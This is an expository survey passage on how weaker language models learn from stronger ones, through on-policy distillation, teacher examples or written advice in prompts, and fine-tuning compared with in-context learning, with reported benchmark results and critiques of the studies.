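On-policy distillation has since become standard among developers of open models. Hugging Face lists GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that used it by July 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialist teachers. Developers also use on-policy distillation to restore abilities that a model has lost in other training.

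### What the developer needs from the teacher

The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and OpenAI's API doesn't provide them, so in practice the teacher has to be an open-weight model or one of the developer's own. This is a significant restriction because the strongest models are closed.

The student may not need the teacher's exact probabilities. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes using only the teacher's ranking of its most likely tokens at each position in the student's text, partly because results with full probabilities depend heavily on the temperature setting, and the best setting differs between pairs of models. This method still requires a teacher that can take the student's unfinished answer as input and output a ranking of possible next tokens.

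### When the teacher's corrections are poor

The student's text can also be unfamiliar to the teacher. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that after a flawed beginning, the teacher may itself favour continuations that contradict the question, in which case training reinforces the error.

The stronger model isn't better at every step, either. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, Saadi and Wang (2026) had a third model score the next tokens that a 1.5B student and a 7B teacher proposed after the same text. The student's token scored at least as high as the teacher's at 28.8% of positions. This doesn't mean the teacher was wrong that often, because the judge was only a 1.5B model and many positions have several reasonable continuations.

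The student learns more from some tokens than from others. Yu and colleagues gave both teacher and student a hint, then ignored the 20% of tokens on which the two models disagreed most. The student made only about half its usual gain in the first 100 steps. Ignoring a random 20% made almost no difference.

Some failures are hard to correct one token at a time. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) studied answers that run on without reaching a conclusion, in models that work with both images and text. Five versions of on-policy distillation failed to fix this problem. The method also undid the improvement that supervised imitation had brought.

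### Steps the student never attempts

A teacher that only comments on the student's work has little chance to show it an approach it never tries. Suppose the teacher gives the right token 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, while the student gives the right one 0.001 and the wrong one 0.999. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, give formulas for how strongly each divergence pushes up the student's raw score for a token. For the right token, with $D$ for the reverse KL at that position, the pushes are

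$$\text{forward: } p - q = 0.899 \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } q\left(\log \frac{p}{q} + D\right) = 0.001 \times (6.80 + 2.29) \approx 0.009$$

The push from reverse KL is about 100 times weaker, because it is multiplied by the student's tiny probability. Forward KL avoids this problem at any single position, but if the student wrote the text, it still has to reach the position where the right token would help.

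This is why developers usually begin with supervised imitation, which teaches the student to use the teacher's approaches, and then use on-policy distillation to make it use them reliably. They can also mix the two divergences. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) keeps reverse KL at every position and adds forward KL where teacher and student disagree most.

### Which of a teacher's improvements reach the student

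Chen and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's gain from reinforcement learning passes to its students. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 7,496 maths problems, which raised its average score on seven tests from 31.5% to 50.4%. They then used it as the teacher for three smaller Qwen3 models, trained on the same problems by plain on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The 0.6B student closed 28% of the gap to the improved teacher, the 1.7B student 40% and the 4B student 82%.

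The seven tests contain 1,566 problems, and each model answered every problem 8 or 16 times. The teacher had become more accurate on 567 of these problems. After plain distillation, the smallest student had also become more accurate on 41% of those 567, the middle one on 61%, and the largest on 66%. Even the largest student, the 4B model, therefore did not improve on about a third of the problems where its teacher had.

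Students trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, also improved on 41%, 65% and 62% of the same problems. Distillation was only about as good on this measure, though it needed a quarter as many attempts. It did far worse with the original 8B model as teacher. The 4B student, which had started almost level with that teacher, lost about a point on average. This fits *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which found that for distillation to work, the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already met in training, and the two must reason in compatible ways.

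Chen and colleagues also divided the problems on which the improved teacher beat the untrained student into those the student had never answered correctly and those it had sometimes answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of problems in each group on which the student's accuracy rose.

| Training | Never right: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Sometimes right: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
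| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 41.0 | 54.9 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 41.6 | 52.7 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 86.1 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 50.7 | 50.3 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Combined method | 48.0 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 83.1 | 77.3 | 88.6 |

Every method worked better on problems the student could already solve some of the time. The student could probably solve many of the other problems occasionally too, because "never right" means no correct answer in 8 or 16 attempts, and a student that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. That would explain why the results on these problems are surprisingly good for a method that can't teach what the student never tries. The success of reinforcement learning without a teacher supports this explanation, since it can only reward correct answers that the student finds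 for itself.

The combined method in the last row uses forward KL on training problems the student never solved and reverse KL on those it sometimes solved. It skips the rest and trains only on selected tokens. It raised the average score across eight tests by 1.5 to 2 points over plain distillation. When students trained on the same selected problems with just one divergence, forward KL led to more newly solved problems at all three sizes, and reverse KL worsened performance on fewer of the partly solved ones, as the formulas predict. Forward KL's advantage is less consistent in the table, where students trained on all the problems. There, the 1.7B student did slightly better with reverse KL. Most of these results come from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance.

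## How much can a weaker model gain from a stronger model's examples in its prompt?

Training a student requires access to its weights, and on-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. Putting a teacher's examples in the prompt requires neither, so it works even when both models are closed. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inference-Time Distillation*, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the student. At October 2025 prices, the student cost less than a seventh as much as the teacher per input token.

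Both models worked as agents, choosing one action at a time and seeing its result before choosing the next. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, an agent has to find, prepare and move objects. In AppWorld, it writes code that operates simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Spotify.

### Retrieving the teacher's steps

The teacher first attempted 500 ALFWorld tasks and 147 AppWorld tasks. For each one, the software stored the goal, the teacher's plan and, at every step, what the teacher observed, how it reasoned and what it did. A small model turned the goals, plans and reasoning into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The student then handled each new task as follows:

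1. The software finds the stored goals most similar to the new one and puts the teacher's plans for them in the student's prompt. The student writes its own plan.
2. Before each action, the software compares the student's situation with every stored step by goal, plan and reasoning, and averages the three similarities.
3. It copies the best matches into the prompt, six for ALFWorld and three for AppWorld. Each comes with a few neighbouring steps, so the student can see what led up to the teacher's action and what followed.
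4. The student writes its reasoning and an action, the environment responds, and the search starts again for the next step.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, including results for a second student, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Student | Benchmark | No examples | With examples | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | ALFWorld | 18 | 87 | 89 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AppWorld | 28 | 55 | 83 | 49% |
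| Llama 3.3 70B | ALFWorld | 50 | 87 | 89 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AppWorld | 11 | 32 | 83 | 29% |

Sarukkai and colleagues also report higher scores for a full system in which GPT-4.1-mini proposes three actions at each step and the teacher takes over if they differ. That system completed 96% of ALFWorld tasks, with the teacher taking 4% of the steps, and 66% of AppWorld tasks, with the teacher taking 22%. Because the teacher took some of the steps, these scores don't measure what the student gained from examples. The researchers describe the AppWorld result as recovering 79% of the teacher's accuracy, which is 66% divided by the teacher's 83%. By the same measure, the student recovers 34% with no examples.

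The ALFWorld result also needs a correction. When the researchers gave the teacher its own past steps as examples, its score rose from 89% to 94%. Measured against 94%, the student recovered 91% of the gap. The teacher wrote these examples itself, so it can't have learned new skills from a stronger model. It presumably gained information about how the simulated household behaves, which the student could use too.

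Accuracy improved little beyond four or five retrieved examples. On ALFWorld, it rose from 75% with one example to 86% with four, and adding six more raised it by at most two points. On AppWorld, it rose from 49% with one example to 57% with five and then fluctuated. Expanding the searchable collection from 100 to 500 demonstrations raised ALFWorld accuracy from 84% to 87%. Putting whole demonstrations in the prompt at the start, instead of short extracts at each step, changed accuracy by at most a point on both benchmarks and increased the cost.

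### How close the test tasks were to the examples

Sarukkai and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks whose tasks share a common structure. ALFWorld's test set is labelled "out-of-distribution" because its rooms are unfamiliar, but the kinds of task are the same as in the demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations to search, the student could nearly always find one of the teacher doing a very similar task.

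AppWorld's tasks vary more, and the student often failed when no example covered what it needed. In one task, it had to remove songs from a Spotify queue. One of the three retrieved demonstrations showed how to read the queue, but none showed how to delete from it. The teacher had solved the same task by deleting from the back, so that the positions of the remaining songs didn't change.

The researchers asked another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, why the student had failed 53 tasks at which the teacher succeeded. It linked 48 of the failures to the examples and attributed 33 of those to a missing operation or strategy. It found only one case where an example had shown the right behaviour and the student hadn't applied it. These counts probably overstate the role of the examples, because the researchers asked the model what the examples had failed to teach. But they fit the overall scores, which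 showed almost full recovery where the examples covered the tasks well and about half where they didn't.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) also tested the effect of similarity between examples and test questions, using tasks where models had to find hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Eight worked examples as complex as the test questions improved some results, but eight simpler examples of the same types of task brought no significant improvement.

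### Recognising a task and learning one

An example in a prompt can show the student which task to do or what format the answer should have. It can also supply facts, such as which commands an app accepts, or demonstrate a procedure the student didn't know. Researchers call identifying the task "task recognition" and learning a new procedure "task learning". You can't tell from a rise in accuracy which of the two has happened.

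One theory treats the student as weighing up the tasks $T$ that it might be facing, given the examples $e$:

$$q(y \mid x, e) = \sum_{T} q(y \mid x, T)\; q(T \mid x, e)$$

Suppose the student answers correctly 90% of the time when it has understood the task and never otherwise. Suppose also that, without examples, it gives the right interpretation a weight of 20%, so its accuracy is 18%. If examples raise that weight to 97%, its accuracy rises to 87%, even though it has learned no new skill. These invented numbers reproduce the ALFWorld result exactly. Under this theory, the student's accuracy can't exceed 90%, however good the examples are.

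The best-known evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested 12 models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. In models that predict the label from the text, replacing the labels with unrelated English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. So the examples mainly supplied the kind of text and the possible answers, while the ability to match the two came from pretraining.

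That finding covers older models and tasks with a short list of possible answers, and even there it had exceptions. One model lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. The finding also doesn't carry over to open-ended answers. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pairing three example questions with answers to questions of a different type. A 7B base model scored 4.13 out of 10 with the mismatched answers, compared with 6.99 with the correct answers and 6.52 with no examples.

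Min and colleagues also found little benefit from more than eight examples, as one would expect if the model only needs to recognise the task. Later models could read much longer prompts, so researchers could try far more examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and others, 2024) showed that large numbers of examples clearly help in tasks such as translation, summarisation and classification. A model doesn't need hundreds of examples to recognise that it should translate, so some of that gain probably comes from learning the task itself.

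Examples seem to have helped in different ways on Sarukkai's two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, performance levelled off quickly and the teacher itself improved, which suggests that examples mostly clarified the task and supplied facts about the environment. On AppWorld, the student more often needed a specific procedure, and it generally succeeded only if the retrieved steps contained one.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

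Examples can also change how a model answers in general. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote three example answers in ChatGPT's style, each with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. They put these in a base model's prompt with some general instructions, 1,011 tokens in all, and called the method URIAL. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while the version its developer had fine-tuned as an assistant averaged 4.44. For Llama 2 7B, the fine-tuned version scored higher, averaging 4.47 against 4.33 for the base version with the prompt.

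Lin and colleagues explain this by comparing the base and fine-tuned models token by token. The base model's most likely next token matched the fine-tuned Llama's answers at 77.7% of positions. Most of the large differences were in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank". These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the scores, like most of LIMA's evidence, are judgements of quality. Lin and colleagues write that coding and maths may still require training.

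Zhao and colleagues retested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations scored out of 10. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.13 with the URIAL prompt, and Meta's fine-tuned version scored 8.00. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the prompt, and the fine-tuned version scored 8.99. The base models did worst on follow-up questions, which the examples didn't include. After the researchers added a follow-up question to each example, Llama's score on those questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

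They also found that a good deal of URIAL's success came from its text-generation settings, which always pick the most likely token and penalise repetition. With those settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.52 on opening questions, compared with 6.99 with the three examples. Adding more good examples helped only up to somewhere between 10 and 30. So a prompt can supply most of an assistant's manner without fine-tuning, but the prompted models still scored clearly below the fine-tuned ones on this test.

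### Examples for models that already reason

In 2022, putting a few worked solutions in the prompt was the standard way to improve a model's maths, but it now does little for most models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other families to reason step by step through grade-school and competition maths problems, with and without worked examples. Once the researchers corrected a scoring error, most models did as well or better without examples. The error had made examples appear to help with grade-school maths, because the scoring program took the last number in each answer, while models without examples often put their result in a box earlier in the text.

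Three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the 2023 models LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen 7B, still became significantly more accurate with examples. The 2023 models were trained on far less step-by-step mathematics than developers now include, so the examples showed them something they couldn't easily produce unaided.

Better examples didn't change the result much. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family. These solutions generally worked better than ordinary examples but rarely better than no examples at all. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most cases, so the models can't have been using much of the content. By contrast, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces more than tripled a 32B Qwen2.5 model's score on a harder maths test.

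Such examples can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's traces for problems similar to each test question. One trace lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by up to 8%. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

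Two problems seem to be involved. The models sometimes treated a similar question as identical to the example and copied its steps. They also failed to adapt a method to a new question. One example listed every pair of neighbours that a rule excluded. The new question asked for seating arrangements in which nobody sits between two other people, so the model should have listed groups of three. Instead it applied a different rule, that no two people could sit together.

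Wang and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. The model first compared the example question with the new one and wrote down which methods would carry over, then solved the new question without seeing the teacher's trace. GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%. The procedure uses more computation per question, but it also beat other methods that use extra computation. Apparently, the useful part of the trace was a short piece of advice that the model couldn't extract while also trying to answer.

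These maths results are consistent with Sarukkai's. A maths problem normally states all the facts the student needs, so an example adds little if the student already knows the methods. An agent in an unfamiliar app lacks facts that it can't work out by reasoning, and examples can supply them.

### Written advice in place of examples

A teacher can also write advice, which is shorter than a set of worked examples and can apply to tasks that look quite different, but the student has to turn it into specific actions. *AgentBrew* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) argues that strong models often write advice that weak models can't use, because it leaves out steps the strong model treats as obvious, relies on concepts the weak model handles badly, or is too general to act on. This resembles the earlier finding that small models often can't finish a correct solution even when given half of it.

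*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and code that an agent loads when a task calls for them. The skills improved the strong agent on every benchmark, but in six of eight cases weaker agents did worse with a skill than without one. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose from 59.0% to 67.5%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. In one example from the paper, the strong agent inspected the files and checked its work without being told to, while the weak agent skipped those steps.

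Jiang and Huang address this problem by testing each piece of advice on the student. The student, Qwen3-14B, attempts a training task. If it fails, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, reads the attempt and writes a short note that lists simple steps and explains when to use them. The student then retries the task with the note in its prompt. If it fails again, the teacher can revise the note, and the software discards the note if the student never succeeds. On new tasks, the student works without the teacher, with the most relevant notes in its prompt. The table compares this method with two alternatives, one of which shows the student the teacher's successful attempts as examples.

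| Help in the student's prompt | Competition maths | Grade-school maths | Programming (MBPP) | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 86.1 | 51.0 | 22.0 | 11.3 |
| Teacher's attempts | 74.3 | 82.6 | 60.5 | 29.2 | 13.2 |
| Tested notes | 76.0 | 88.2 | 61.2 | 31.6 | 15.4 |

Tested notes did best throughout, but most of the gain came from having any help from the teacher. On AppWorld's normal tasks, tested notes beat examples by four tasks out of 168. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed 41.1% of those tasks on its own, so the student recovered half the gap. The clearest difference was in grade-school maths, where tested notes raised the student's score and examples lowered it. Testing mattered there, because untested notes scored 84.6%, less than no notes at all. In competition maths, untested notes scored 75.6%, almost the same as tested ones.

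Testing doesn't filter out every useless note, because a student may succeed on a retry by luck. If it could solve a problem 30% of the time unaided, it would succeed at least once in three retries 66% of the time, even if the note were useless. Retrieval is also imperfect. One note told the student to simplify factorials before multiplying them out, and the software retrieved it for 1,200 test problems, far more than can have involved factorials. The student solved 55.6% of those, compared with 76% of competition problems overall. Jiang and Huang take this as evidence that the note generalises, but the figure doesn't show that the note helped.

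Lan and colleagues instead adapted the advice by comparing the strong and weak agents' steps on the same tasks and editing the skill to spell out what the weak agent had missed. They repeated this up to six times. In all eight cases, the weak agent then scored higher than it had without a skill. But the improvement closed anywhere from 4% to 100% of the gap with the strong agent using the original skill, and less than 20% in half the cases. The researchers conclude that missing steps are much easier to supply than missing ability. Where the approach worked, the adapted skill could also help with related tasks. One adapted for editing spreadsheets raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on questions about tables to 69.2%, from 44.4% with the original skill.

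A stronger model doesn't always write more useful guidance. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had five models write skills from records of six models' own attempts. The skills helped in 75% of combinations and did harm in most of the rest. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 itself scored highest but wrote the least useful skills, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful. GPT-5.4 also gained more from skills on those tasks (9.7 points on average) than the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B (1.5 points). *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that several studies found larger relative gains for weaker models, but treats this as a hypothesis because the studies measured gains differently.

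On ALFWorld, the written skills changed average scores by between −1.7 and +4.9 points, whereas Sarukkai's examples raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 69 points. Huang's models were stronger to begin with, and the skills summarised their own experience, not a teacher's. The format may also matter, because one fixed summary can't show a student what to do in its current situation the way examples retrieved at every step can.

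A strong model can also write software to perform the difficult part of a procedure, so the student doesn't need to learn it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that ready-made solvers and automatic checks on answer format helped weaker models more than prompts that encouraged longer reasoning.

### The running costs

Examples make every call to the student longer. In Sarukkai's ALFWorld experiment, the student's average input per step rose from about 1,500 tokens to 5,100. The student also needed fewer steps, so the cost per task rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 cents, compared with 5.9 cents for the teacher. The cost per completed task fell from about 10 cents to 3. Examples are therefore worth the extra cost only when they turn many failures into successes, which they don't for strong models in maths.

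The teacher's demonstrations also cost money. The 500 for ALFWorld cost $29.50, and using the student with examples instead of the teacher would save that much after roughly 900 tasks. Advice can take longer to pay for itself. Jiang and Huang spent about $116 on notes for a set of computer-terminal tasks. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model then cost 4 cents per task and the larger one 6 cents, so it would take about 5,800 tasks to recover the cost of the notes. The notes raised the smaller model's score from 45.3% to 51.6%, just above the larger model's 50.0%, but with only 64 test tasks, that is an improvement of four tasks.

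Caching, which stores the processed form of a prompt, can reduce the repeated computation. Lin and colleagues point out that this suits a fixed prompt like URIAL's, which the software needs to process only once. Examples chosen separately for each question are usually more relevant, but the software has to process them each time.

The length of text a model can read also limits how many examples fit in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues used at most four of DeepSeek-R1's solutions because the solutions were so long. Performance can suffer well before the prompt is full. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that adding examples helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below its level with no examples. The study attributes this decline to long prompts impairing reasoning and examples distracting the model from the question.

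Examples can also teach a model accidental patterns. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) tested prompts in which the examples of one category were long and those of the other were short. With about eight or more examples, models began to use length as a clue to the category, and the effect usually grew as more were added. A stronger model's answers may contain many such patterns, and adding examples to improve coverage also strengthens them.

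Context distillation can remove the charge on every call by moving the prompt's effect into the weights.

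## Which generalises further from the same examples, fine-tuning or prompting?

A developer with a few hundred answers from a teacher model can train the student model on them or put them in the student's prompt. The better choice depends partly on cost and partly on how well the student handles questions the answers don't cover. Researchers have compared the two methods many times and got conflicting results, partly because some of the comparisons were unfair.

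### What a fair comparison has to match

A comparison of the two methods should use the same student model and the same examples. Many early comparisons used different models. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most studies had prompted very large models such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and fine-tuned much smaller ones such as RoBERTa-large (about 350 million). GPT-3 is about 500 times larger, and this difference in size may explain why prompting seemed to work better on out-of-distribution questions.

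They repeated the comparison with OPT models in seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model learned from 16 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test used sentence pairs that use the same words but often differ in meaning, like "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge", to catch models that only look for shared words. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning was 8 to 12 percentage points more accurate than prompting on average. At 30 billion, the two methods were within 2 points of each other.

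A fair comparison should also put equal effort into tuning each method. Fine-tuning depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model), while prompting depends on the wording and order of the examples. The figures above come from checkpoints that did best on ordinary questions. Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning does better than prompting at 30 billion parameters, but that conclusion seems to rest on checkpoints they picked by their scores on the out-of-distribution test, which a developer usually can't do.

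*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists further flaws in earlier work. One study whose results favoured prompting had fine-tuned its models for a single pass over the training examples, and others gave the two methods different numbers of examples. Computation is harder to equalise, because the two methods use it at different stages.

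Most of the data in these comparisons was not written by a stronger model. People labelled Mosbach's sentence pairs, and programs generated many of the newer tests. The main exception is a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, who used answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The other experiments show how a student learns from text in general, so applying their results to a teacher's text assumes that the student learns from it in the same way.

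### Why training on "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

Fine-tuning can fail at an inference that looks trivial. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that this keeps the facts from overlapping with pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in each order, with 30 wordings of each. The table gives the percentage of new questions answered with an exact match.

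| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model couldn't name the film's director when given the title. It gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, a bigger dataset and extra facts stated in both orders didn't help. But models can easily reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt.

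The training loss explains much of this. Probabilities for which name goes with which description ought to obey Bayes' rule:

$$q(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{q(\text{description} \mid \text{name}) \; q(\text{name})}{q(\text{description})}$$

A language model computes the probability of a description given a name separately from the probability of the name given the description, each from the text that comes before. Raising the first therefore doesn't automatically raise the second, as it would if the model calculated the second from the first. Training on sentences that put the name first adjusts how the model predicts the description from the name, but no term in the loss rewards it for producing the name after the description.

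When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't need a stored link in either direction. The question repeats the description, so the model can match it to the same words earlier in the prompt and copy the name beside them.

Results from models with other training objectives support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in text, got about 80% on one reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals.

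Berglund's experiment is about storing facts, because its random pairs of names and descriptions contained none of GPT-4's ability. It was supervised imitation only in form, in that GPT-4 supplied the names and descriptions and was stronger than GPT-3.

### Broader tests with invented facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on several kinds of inference. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the whole set in its prompt. They then checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability, without showing it the options.

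In Berglund's test on celebrities, the prompted model was almost always right about reversed facts, and the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong. These results overstate the difference between the two methods. There were four names to choose from, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the original model did score near that. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it tended to choose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to learn the reversed facts.

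Prompting had a smaller advantage on reversed comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a large one on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements like "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning did better than chance on syllogisms, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble ordinary word associations.

The largest dataset was closer to real knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the words with invented ones. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". They wrote the facts up as 2,200 short documents, and the prompted model saw only an eighth of these, because longer prompts caused interference. There were four tests:

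- On rephrased facts from the training set, prompting was somewhat better.
- On reversed facts, prompting had a clearer advantage, but fine-tuning also beat chance. A model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to class them as birds, even if it only ever read "birds include eagles".
- On syllogisms, prompting again had a clear advantage.
- On held-out categories, where the training set gave only the parent category and the model had to infer everything else, both routes did badly and prompting helped very little.

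The benefits of prompting also depend on the model and the material. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the prompted model did much worse. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. They tested no models outside the Gemini family.

### Adding the inferences to the training data

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt but not from its weights, it can first draw the inference in the prompt and then be trained on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence in isolation. They also gave it the whole training set along with one document and asked for everything that followed from that document. They then fine-tuned on the original and new text together.

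This brought fine-tuning level with prompting on the celebrities and often put it ahead on the larger dataset. It also worked for the 8B model. Splitting documents into single sentences made the extra text more useful, probably because a model learns little from the second version of a fact when it can predict that version from the first in the same document.

The extra text states only consequences of the original facts. For reversals, it can include the statements used in the test, so the improvement doesn't mean that training generalises better. The model generalises beforehand, while the facts are in its prompt, and training then stores the results. Context distillation works in a similar way. A stronger teacher could presumably write the inferences for a student that can't draw them reliably.

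### Learning rules

Examples often demonstrate a procedure instead of stating facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure that resembles taking derivatives in calculus. It turns $64^x$ into $x^{64}$ and sin into "meep", with further rules for products. The model saw some combinations of expressions and had to transform others. Prompting did better with few examples, but fine-tuning kept improving as the number grew, while prompting's score stayed much the same. With eight examples, fine-tuning also improved when the training examples named the types of expression involved before giving the answer. Naming them after the answer didn't help, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra work the model did at test time, as it partly does with reasoning traces.

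A developer can also state a rule outright. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the source code of Python functions and asked what the functions would return, without showing them worked examples of those functions. The models also needed training on other functions with both code and worked examples, to learn how code relates to results. The code for one function could then replace up to 100 worked examples, but the models followed it less reliably than when the same code was in a prompt.

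Fine-tuning did much better than prompting in an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, in which models had to work out hidden rules from examples. The researchers invented simple languages whose "sentences" are strings of digits, letters or rare tokens. In one language, a particular part of the string can be "1 2 3" or "3 1", and larger parts combine in set orders. Eighteen base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, received between 1 and 1,024 strings and no instructions. The researchers compared fine-tuning at its best number of training passes with prompting at its best number of repetitions in the prompt.

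The probability that a model gives to correct strings can't be used to compare fine-tuning and prompting directly, because both shift all the model's probabilities. The study instead measured how often the model gave a correct string a higher probability than one with a single mistake. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and perfect discrimination scores 1.

Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting for most models, and the gap widened with more examples, although prompting came close with Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied far more. With prompts limited to 32 strings, the most that every model could process, the Qwen and Mistral families scored 0.78 and Llama 3 models only 0.59. Prompting also did worse when the strings used tokens that are rare in pretraining data.

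Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well on versions of the language with one to five changed rules, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. This tie is hard to interpret as a measure of generalisation. If "1 2 3" becomes "1 3 2" in the new language, the model could not have learned that from the examples, and a model that had learned the old rule perfectly would reject the new strings. With Mosbach's sentence pairs, where the same principles apply to unfamiliar topics, Ghosh and colleagues found fine-tuning better on both familiar and unfamiliar material. They consider that test less reliable, partly because newer models may have already seen the data.

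### Learning a manner of answering from GPT-4 Turbo

Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting using examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. They tested two weaker models, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts held up to 50 examples for Mistral and 250 for Llama, while fine-tuning used from 3 examples to all 4,000. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT-Bench's two-part conversations, so the scores reflect style at least as much as accuracy.

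On opening questions, fine-tuning and prompting performed almost equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples. Prompting reached its best result with only 20 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match it.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting on follow-up questions for both students. Each example contained only one question and answer, so follow-ups were a new kind of task. Fine-tuned students improved at them with more examples and nearly matched the assistant versions made by the models' developers. Prompted students got worse with more examples and ended up below the base model given no examples. They seem to have copied the single-exchange format. Adding follow-up questions to the examples reduces this problem.

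Three examples in the prompt changed Mistral's next-token probabilities mainly at the start of an answer. After a few words, the base model predicted nearly the same tokens with or without the examples, presumably because the opening had already set the style. Fine-tuning on three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer, and more data changed them further.

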